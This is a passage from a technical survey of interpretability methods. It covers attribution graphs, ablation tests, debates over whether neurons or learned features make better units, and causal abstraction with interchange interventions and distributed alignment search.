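| "Dallas" | "Texas" fell, while "say a capital" hardly changed | The model named other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" fell, while "Texas" hardly changed | "Say Austin" features became weaker |
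| "say a capital" | "Say Austin" features became weaker | The model named things that were not capitals |

To test the intermediate step more directly, the researchers made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places other than US states also worked, though some swaps needed a stronger intervention.

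The California swap is good evidence that features between the city and the answer can determine which capital the model names. It doesn't show how much the preference for "Austin" normally depends on them, since the shortcut also contributed. Ordinary ablation, which sets features to zero, often changed the output too little, so the researchers had to push features to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why ablating them has too little effect.

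Some of the effects on other features were close to guaranteed. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the model run from there, with attention still frozen. A feature that reads directly from the inhibited one then has to change as the graph predicts. In the numerical example, suppressing "Dallas" would almost automatically weaken "Texas". Checking whether "Austin" also becomes less likely is a more informative test, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

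They also found signs of planning in rhymed couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probable last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

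These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested the Dallas result more widely in another model, Gemma-2-2B. They automatically grouped features by their responses to several related prompts. For 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, they suppressed the features for one state's prompt and amplified those for the other's. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. They did not freeze attention, so the later layers could respond freely.

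However, the researchers tried different combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair and kept the best. Some successes may therefore have come from promoting the capital directly, which would not test the intermediate step. The success rate also varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

High influence in a graph wasn't enough to redirect the answer. In 49 swaps towards Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups that people had labelled succeeded 38 times. Features chosen only for their influence succeeded at most 6 times, even with about 100 features per swap, possibly because many influential features concern capitals in general and don't distinguish Austin from Sacramento.

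### How well graphs predict ablations

Successful case studies don't show whether a typical edge is right. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, in the original 18-layer model, and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order. Graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect which others, but they contain many errors.

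Attribution graphs are less reliable across many layers. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. Claims that one feature affects another a layer or two later are therefore safer than claims about long chains, and both are safer than claims about exactly how much a feature contributed.

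Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. Their models process the prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one step, not the whole image. For each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one in the original model, and measured the change in the other 29. The median rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were:

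| Model | Stream of the explained feature | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 0.57 |

The graphs for FLUX.1[schnell] came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may not be typical. They also show that a more complete graph isn't necessarily more accurate. Error nodes made up about 30% of the quantity being explained for image features and only 3.5% for text features, yet the graphs for text features predicted the effects of ablations less accurately.

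One of the graphs' predictions matched the finished images well. In FLUX.1[schnell], which uses four steps, the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, so interventions on text features should work only early on. Suppressing text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

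Another experiment compared graphs with a simpler way of choosing features. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. Across eight prompts of this kind, it produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing one feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three related features from its graph raised it to 82.1%. Replacing those three with features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one gave 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, suppressing the features from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. The person who labelled the images didn't know which method had produced them.

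Evidence about models that combine images and text is more preliminary. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-it, which answers questions about pictures. They report that features combining a visual pattern with its meaning appear only in the higher layers, and they traced circuits for tasks such as visual arithmetic. But they ran their interventions on the replacement model and judged the results by inspection. The tests therefore show that the circuits matter in the replacement model, but not whether the original model uses them.

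### What a graph leaves out

As with RelP in the previous section, freezing attention hides why information moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding the results to the graphs. A head's attention depends on what it reads at two positions, so one can divide the credit among pairs of features, one from each position. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens. In 2026, Draye and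 colleagues still list frozen attention as a limitation of their software.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them. Larger transcoders reduce the errors, though with diminishing returns. Error nodes at least make the gap visible, since a graph without them would look complete.

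Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity affects the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. If it suppresses them by mistake, the model may invent an answer, but the graph won't show the features that should have prevented this. Researchers can look for these features by comparing prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the made-up "Michael Batkin", and then add them to the graph. Mazur and colleagues can also trace an inactive feature directly, because its pre-activation still has a value when the feature is off. Both methods require someone to suspect which feature is missing.

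A deeper objection is that the replacement may compute the same results in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could do this, and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. They reply that a graph provides hypotheses, which researchers should test in the original model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, introducing replications by researchers from several organisations, compare the work to biology, where scientists study mechanisms that nobody designed. This defence is reasonable for the Dallas example, where interventions in the original model support the role of the Texas features, but it offers less support for the many edges in the same graph that nobody has tested.

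## How the answer changes with the unit: weights, neurons, heads and features

Attribution graphs trace outputs to learned features, whereas Wang and colleagues explained the Mary sentence with attention heads. Other researchers trace outputs to neurons or weights. Two accounts of the same output can therefore conflict because researchers used different units or different methods of scoring them.

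### Why credit does not add up

Suppose that a and b are two neurons, each with an activation of 1, and that a coarser description treats them as one unit. The effect of ablating that unit depends on how later layers combine the two neurons:

| Output | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
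| They add: a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| They cancel: a − b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Two neurons' separate scores can add up to less or more than their score as a pair. If their effects cancel, the pair scores 0 even though each neuron matters. GPT-2 small's later MLPs are redundant on the indirect object task. The model's name mover and negative name mover heads partly cancel, so scoring them as one unit would hide part of what each group does.

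Changing the level of description can also change a ranking even when the effects add up. Suppose the logit difference is 4. Five features for one concept contribute 0.6 each, or 3 in total, and an unrelated feature contributes the other 1. A ranking of single features puts the unrelated one first. Ablating any one of the five leaves a logit difference of 3.4, or odds of about 30 to 1 for the right answer, so none of them looks important. Ablating all five reduces the difference to 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

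Knowledge of facts seems to be spread across many neurons. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. A search for a single neuron that holds the fact would therefore tend to fail, even though the group of neurons can be interpreted.

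### When learned features split or absorb one another

A language model's architecture sets the number of neurons and heads, but researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has. In a larger SAE, one feature for Texas may be replaced by several narrower ones, such as Texan cities and Texan politics, which is called feature splitting. Each narrower feature has a smaller effect than the original, even though the language model hasn't changed. The five features in the example above could correspond to a single feature in a smaller SAE.

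Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with T and another for Texas, with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Both should be active on the word "Texas", and if each has an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. But the SAE could instead learn a "Texas" direction that includes the "starts with T" direction. The sum of the two original directions has a length of √2, so one feature with a direction of length 1 along that sum can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with T" feature that is inactive on "Texas".

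Absorption can make an attribution misleading. If the model has to name the first letter of "Texas", the "Texas" feature carries the first-letter information and the "starts with T" feature is off. Ablating "starts with T" therefore has no effect, and someone could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter here.

Barez and colleagues include splitting, absorption, duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training among the known failures of SAEs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, reports that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A supposed "God" feature, for example, responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Two attribution graphs for the same prompt could therefore show different causes if the researchers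 trained different features.

### One method on several kinds of unit

Arora and colleagues ran Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ranking for circuits of every size, on five kinds of unit. Two of these, whole components and edges, are also used in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The other three are MLP neurons, MLP neurons together with attention heads, and SAE features of the MLP outputs. The researchers scored these three kinds separately at each token, so a neuron counts as ten units in a ten-token prompt. They tested them only on Llama-3.1-8B, using four subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks.

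Matryoshka had the highest CPR for every kind of unit. On compactness, which rewards small circuits that still favour the right answer, it was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the unit. It was ahead when trained more often on small circuits.

These results compare methods but don't show which unit gives the smallest explanation. The finer units were tested on different tasks, and equal percentages mean very different numbers of units. One percent of Llama's components is about ten heads and MLPs, while 1% of its neurons at a single token is about 4,600. The SAE feature circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error, which had its own score, so part of such a circuit may have no interpretation.

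Neurons also exposed a problem with the method's settings that had not mattered for components. On arithmetic tasks, Matryoshka's neuron circuits were at first less compact than those from integrated gradients. The trouble was Adam, the standard optimiser that adjusts the scores during training. On the first step, Adam changes each score in proportion to

g / (|g| + ε),

where g is the gradient for that unit and ε is a small constant. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001 both give a value very close to 1. A neuron with almost no effect then moves as far in the ranking as one with a large effect. With ε at 0.01, the values are about 0.91 and 0.01. Raising ε closed the gap. Without that check, the result could have passed for evidence that neurons are poor units.

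For whole components, the methods mostly agreed about attention heads but disagreed about MLPs. Every method ranked the same units, so this disagreement came from the methods. Patching, expected gradients, AttnLRP and the mask-learning methods ranked the MLPs much as Matryoshka did, while the gradient methods that performed poorly on the benchmark did not. A likely reason is that replacing a whole MLP in Llama changes about 14,000 neurons at once, and a gradient measured at the clean prompt predicts the effect of such a large change poorly.

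Arora and colleagues also tested whether a ranking learned on one task could identify a circuit for another, again using Llama's components. Rankings transferred best between tasks whose scores were most strongly correlated. Heads 15.13 and 16.21 ranked high for subtraction, addition and arithmetic with months, which suggests that the model reuses them for several kinds of calculation. This evidence covers only heads, so the neurons or features that do the rest of the calculation could still differ from task to task.

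Weights can be units too, and a small share of the weight changes from fine-tuning can be enough to carry a behaviour.

### The argument for learned features

Superposition is the main reason to prefer learned features to neurons. If several features share a neuron, the neuron's score mixes their effects, and ablating it to study one output would also disturb unrelated features.

Two studies from 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons are hard to interpret. One rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The other, by OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

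A polysemantic neuron, meaning one that seems to respond to several unrelated things, isn't proof of superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose a network with two neurons represents one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and the network has as many dimensions as it needs. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it represents a single concept that the observer doesn't recognise. The discussion of that post gives the example of entropy, which rises when two gases mix and in other situations that would look unrelated to anyone who had never heard of it.

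Learned features also leave something out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs then available. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have changed since 2024, but the comparison shows why a small reconstruction error can still leave out a large part of what the model does. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the model itself.

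### The case that neurons are already good units

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition.

In most current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so it pushes the stream towards w on some inputs and towards −w on others. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately and estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

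The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool had reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but it used only earlier words, so it didn't detect that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". Cammarata calls the 90% a rough estimate.

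According to Cammarata, most apparent mixtures come from neurons that start by detecting one thing and extend to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. The combination looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the end of training. Cammarata also reinterprets the image-recognition circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later part should recover it from their combination, but Cammarata found none that did.

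Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about causes in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Because they ablated all the weak activations together, weak neurons backing one another up can't explain the result. The strong neurons may still have compensated for some of what was removed.

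They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Modes are a better basis for attribution than a list of texts that activate the neuron, because the neuron may play the same role in two texts that look unrelated.

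Shone and Dunlap's results help to reconcile the two sides. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. So a neuron can add several unrelated concepts across a large collection of texts but only one on a given prompt. This variety makes it hard to give a neuron a permanent label, but it matters less for explaining a single output.

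Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, so explaining a behaviour with neurons need not take more units. A *Literature Review* of their paper reports that neurons had looked worse than SAE features under integrated gradients, and that switching to RelP removed the difference. The apparent disadvantage of neurons was therefore at least partly due to the scoring method. RelP is not a better choice for every unit, though, since it did poorly at ranking GPT-2 small's whole components.

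### Critics of the neuron view

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. These are their results for dense models, which have no separate experts:

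| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so larger models look sparser by this measure. They look more complicated by the number of neurons needed, which still rose about twentyfold in Gemma 3 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

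The number of neurons matters more to a reader than their share of the total, and nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts. However, these neurons preserve everything the model predicts about the next word. An explanation of why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John" can leave out the neurons that contribute equally to both names, so its circuit can be far smaller.

inneratom-ai also question how sparse Goodfire's model is. Its tokens all pass through one shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting that expert, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A ranking of all the active neurons together would need 12% for the same loss. This weakens the headline figure but still leaves the large majority of neurons dispensable on any one token.

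The router may also account for some of this apparent selectivity. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will seem selective because they receive a narrow range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. They have not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity, and they are still preparing a test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

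In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a different worry, about the texts used for testing. Because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond ordinary text in one way, by using a neuron's description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description can be used to find new inputs that fit it, but inputs that activate the neuron without fitting its description are more worrying.

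Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. One piece of evidence is that a method for dividing a model's weights into separate components yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. With superposition, one would expect more. If Linsefors is right, neurons would be suitable units for the MLPs, but researchers would still need learned directions to describe what the residual stream carries between layers.

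### Describing a neuron and crediting it

A neuron can be easy to describe without causing a given output. A *Titanic* neuron will be active throughout a story about the ship, but it may have no effect on whether the next word is "he" or "she". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for caution by collecting cases in which standard methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so a readable explanation is weak evidence unless it does better than those the same method produces for a random network.

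The reverse also happens. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John at all. Leaving aside later layers and normalisation, what a neuron adds to a word's logit is

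activation × (w · u),

where u is the direction that the model's last matrix uses to score that word. A description of the inputs covers only the activation. On these prompts the John neuron has a negative activation, so it adds −w. If the activation were −2 and w · u were −0.5, the neuron would add 1 to the logit for "John", and nothing in a list of texts that activate it would reveal this.

Tigges and colleagues' tests differ in how much they show about causes. In one, judges given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This tests association, and it is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the simulated values into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The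 description therefore captures much of the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, at least when the neuron fires strongly.

A neuron can be a mediocre detector of a concept and still steer a model's behaviour effectively. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly finds a link between how effectively a feature steers a model and its connections to later parts of the model.

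### Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart

If two methods rank the same units differently on the same prompts, the choice of unit can't explain the difference. The dispute over Llama's MLPs is one example, and the poor neuron rankings that a better value of ε corrected are another. Switching the method to RelP also closed the gap between neurons and SAE features, which had looked like a difference between units.

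Redundancy, cancellation, splitting and absorption would make the answer differ between units even if measurements were perfect. Much of the argument about neurons is about which texts to test, how weak an activation to count, and whether sparsity means a small share or a small number, rather than about these effects or measurement error.

Accounts that use different units conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention. If one account says that five features each add 0.6 to the logit difference, and another says that a single concept made up of those features adds 3, both predict that ablating all five will lower the logit difference by 3. If it falls by only 1, both accounts are wrong about how much those features contribute.

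## When a higher-level algorithm is a true account of the network

Researchers can also use interventions to test whether an algorithm, such as the three-step rule for the Mary sentence, describes the network. They change one step of the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two still give the same answer. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

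A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the subtotal. The subtotal is 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the 4 with the 9 in the first calculation makes the algorithm give 9 + 5 = 14. To test the network, one copies the activations thought to carry the subtotal from the second run into the first and checks whether the output is 14. The unmodified runs give 9 and 15, so an output of 14 is evidence that the network computes a subtotal and stores it in those activations.

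This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with the expected result derived beforehand from an algorithm. The base is the input that receives the new value, and the source is the input that supplies it.

### Matching interventions at two levels

To compare an algorithm with a network, one first needs an alignment between them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this as a separate group of network units for each variable in the algorithm, plus a rule that translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable. Some units may be left over. If N is the network, A is the algorithm and τ is the translation from activations to values, then A is a causal abstraction of N when

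τ(N after intervention i) = A after intervention ω(i),

where ω(i) is the algorithm's counterpart of i. On the left, one intervenes in the network and then translates the result upwards. On the right, one translates the intervention upwards and then runs the algorithm. The two must match for every intervention that has a counterpart.

The standard example is hierarchical equality, which asks whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). The answer is "true" for AABB because both pairs match, "true" for ABBC because neither does, and "false" for ABCC because only the second does. An obvious algorithm compares the two items in each pair and then compares the two results.

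Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. In simplified form, it computes

p = |x₁ − x₂|,  q = |x₃ − x₄|,  y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q),

and answers "false" if y is above zero and "true" otherwise. The alignment matches p with the first comparison and q with the second, where 0 means that the pair matches and any other value means that it doesn't. With A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, some runs are:

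| Run | p | q | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True |
| ABCC | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False | False |
| AABB, with p from ABCC | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False | False |
| ABBC | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | True | True |
| AABB, with p from ABBC | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False | False |

In the third row, the base is AABB and the source is ABCC. After the swap, the algorithm treats the first pair as different and the second as matching, so its output changes from "true" to "false". The network's output changes too. The last row is a harder test because AABB and ABBC both have the answer "true", so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would leave the output at "true". The network outputs "false", which matches the algorithm's output after the swap.

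With three symbols there are only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues could check every swap in their full network. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each comparison. The network and the algorithm agreed every time.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can build any alignment from three steps: ignoring some units, grouping others into one variable, and treating different values as the same. Here the algorithm ignores how the network combines p and q, and treats p = 1 and p = 2 as the same value. It still matches the network for three letters, but not for all numbers. For the input 1, 201, 1, 2, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "true". But p is 200, q is 1 and y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the simplified network answers "false". An algorithm can therefore be a true account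 of a network for one set of inputs but not for a larger set.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few real networks match an algorithm perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close they come:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tested).

IIA is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a network can get every answer right without following the proposed algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that does this. One unit, d₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies d₂. Since no other unit depends on d₁, replacing its value with the one from another input never changes the output. If pairs match half the time, then under the two-comparison algorithm,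 half of the swaps should change the answer. The circuit's IIA for the first comparison is therefore 50%, the same score that swapping any irrelevant unit would get on this task.

### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on hierarchical equality, they found no groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons. After rotating the activation space, however, they could match each comparison to a set of directions spread across many neurons.

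Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. If r_base and r_source are the activations at the same place in the two runs, the swap is

r_new = r_base + QᵀQ(r_source − r_base),

where the rows of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. This replaces the part of the activation along those directions and keeps the rest. Suppose that the activations are (3, 1) for the base and (1, 5) for the source, and that Q contains the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction the base has the value 2.6 and the source has 4.6. The swap adds the difference of 2, which gives (4.2, 2.6). Along the perpendicular direction, the value is 1.8 both before and after.

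The training works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of directions.
2. Draw a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out the answer after the swap.
3. Make the swap in the network, and measure how much probability the network gives to that answer.
4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to raise this probability, leaving the network's own weights alone.
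5. After many repetitions, measure IIA on pairs of inputs that were not used in training.

A low IIA may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that the researchers looked in the wrong layer or allowed too few directions. A high IIA can also mislead, because DAS searches for the directions that make the algorithm look right. It could find a direction that has an effect only when someone intervenes on it, as the next section discusses.

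Researchers who can retrain the network can also use interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab post describes. It adjusts the network's weights until the swaps give the algorithm's answers. This produces a network with a known structure, but it doesn't explain one that already exists.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that should not affect the network's behavior if the hypothesis is true. For the input AABB, the two-comparison algorithm uses only the fact that both pairs match. Researchers can therefore take the activations for the first comparison from CCAB, where the first pair also matches, and those for the second from ABCC, where the second pair does. They take any activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis from randomly chosen inputs. The procedure replaces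 the value carried by every connection in the network this way.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "true". If performance drops, the network was using information that the hypothesis left out. The swaps described above test whether changing a variable changes the answer as predicted, while causal scrubbing tests whether anything besides the listed variables affects the answer.

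### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

If DAS finds variables that a model really uses, they should be informative on inputs unlike those used in the search. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, then tried to predict whether the model's answers were correct.

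Their main method is counterfactual simulation. In the indirect object task, the algorithm has a variable for whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. The researchers take the part of a new sentence's activation that carries this variable and insert it into several familiar sentences with other names. If the model then outputs the name in the position that is correct for the new sentence each time, it has probably computed the variable correctly, and they predict that its answer to the new sentence is correct.

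They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the prompt's last token. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
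|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Factual recall: new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 settings with changed inputs, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. It had less of an advantage on familiar inputs. In the price task, for example, it scored 0.907, below the probe's 0.955.

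Part of the improvement came from the method, not the variables. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the activations that DAS had found, it scored 0.693 for the new currency format and 0.806 for the foreign names. Both scores are higher than the probe scores in the table but well below those of counterfactual simulation.

These results are good evidence that DAS can find variables that a model uses on inputs beyond those in the search. Variables with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this no longer held once IIA was close to 100%. Some activations in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer.

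### Many perfect accounts of one small network

A high IIA is evidence for an algorithm, but another algorithm might score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

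In one of two searches, they listed the network's possible circuits and ran each as if it were a complete network. 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, they then looked for every way to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, after excluding any mapping contained in another. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so IIA couldn't settle which one the network used or where.

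The numbers grew quickly in larger networks. These are the medians for networks with two hidden layers, leaving out those for which the search found nothing:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Readings of perfect circuits | Perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The counts of readings are too low because the researchers had to skip circuits that included most of the network.

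When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. A likely reason is that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can be dropped or reinterpreted.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so many explanations can fit them all. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs, which could rule out more explanations, but it also has vastly more parts, which could allow more. Méloux and colleagues also tested a network on somewhat more realistic data, training it to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid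 circuits there.

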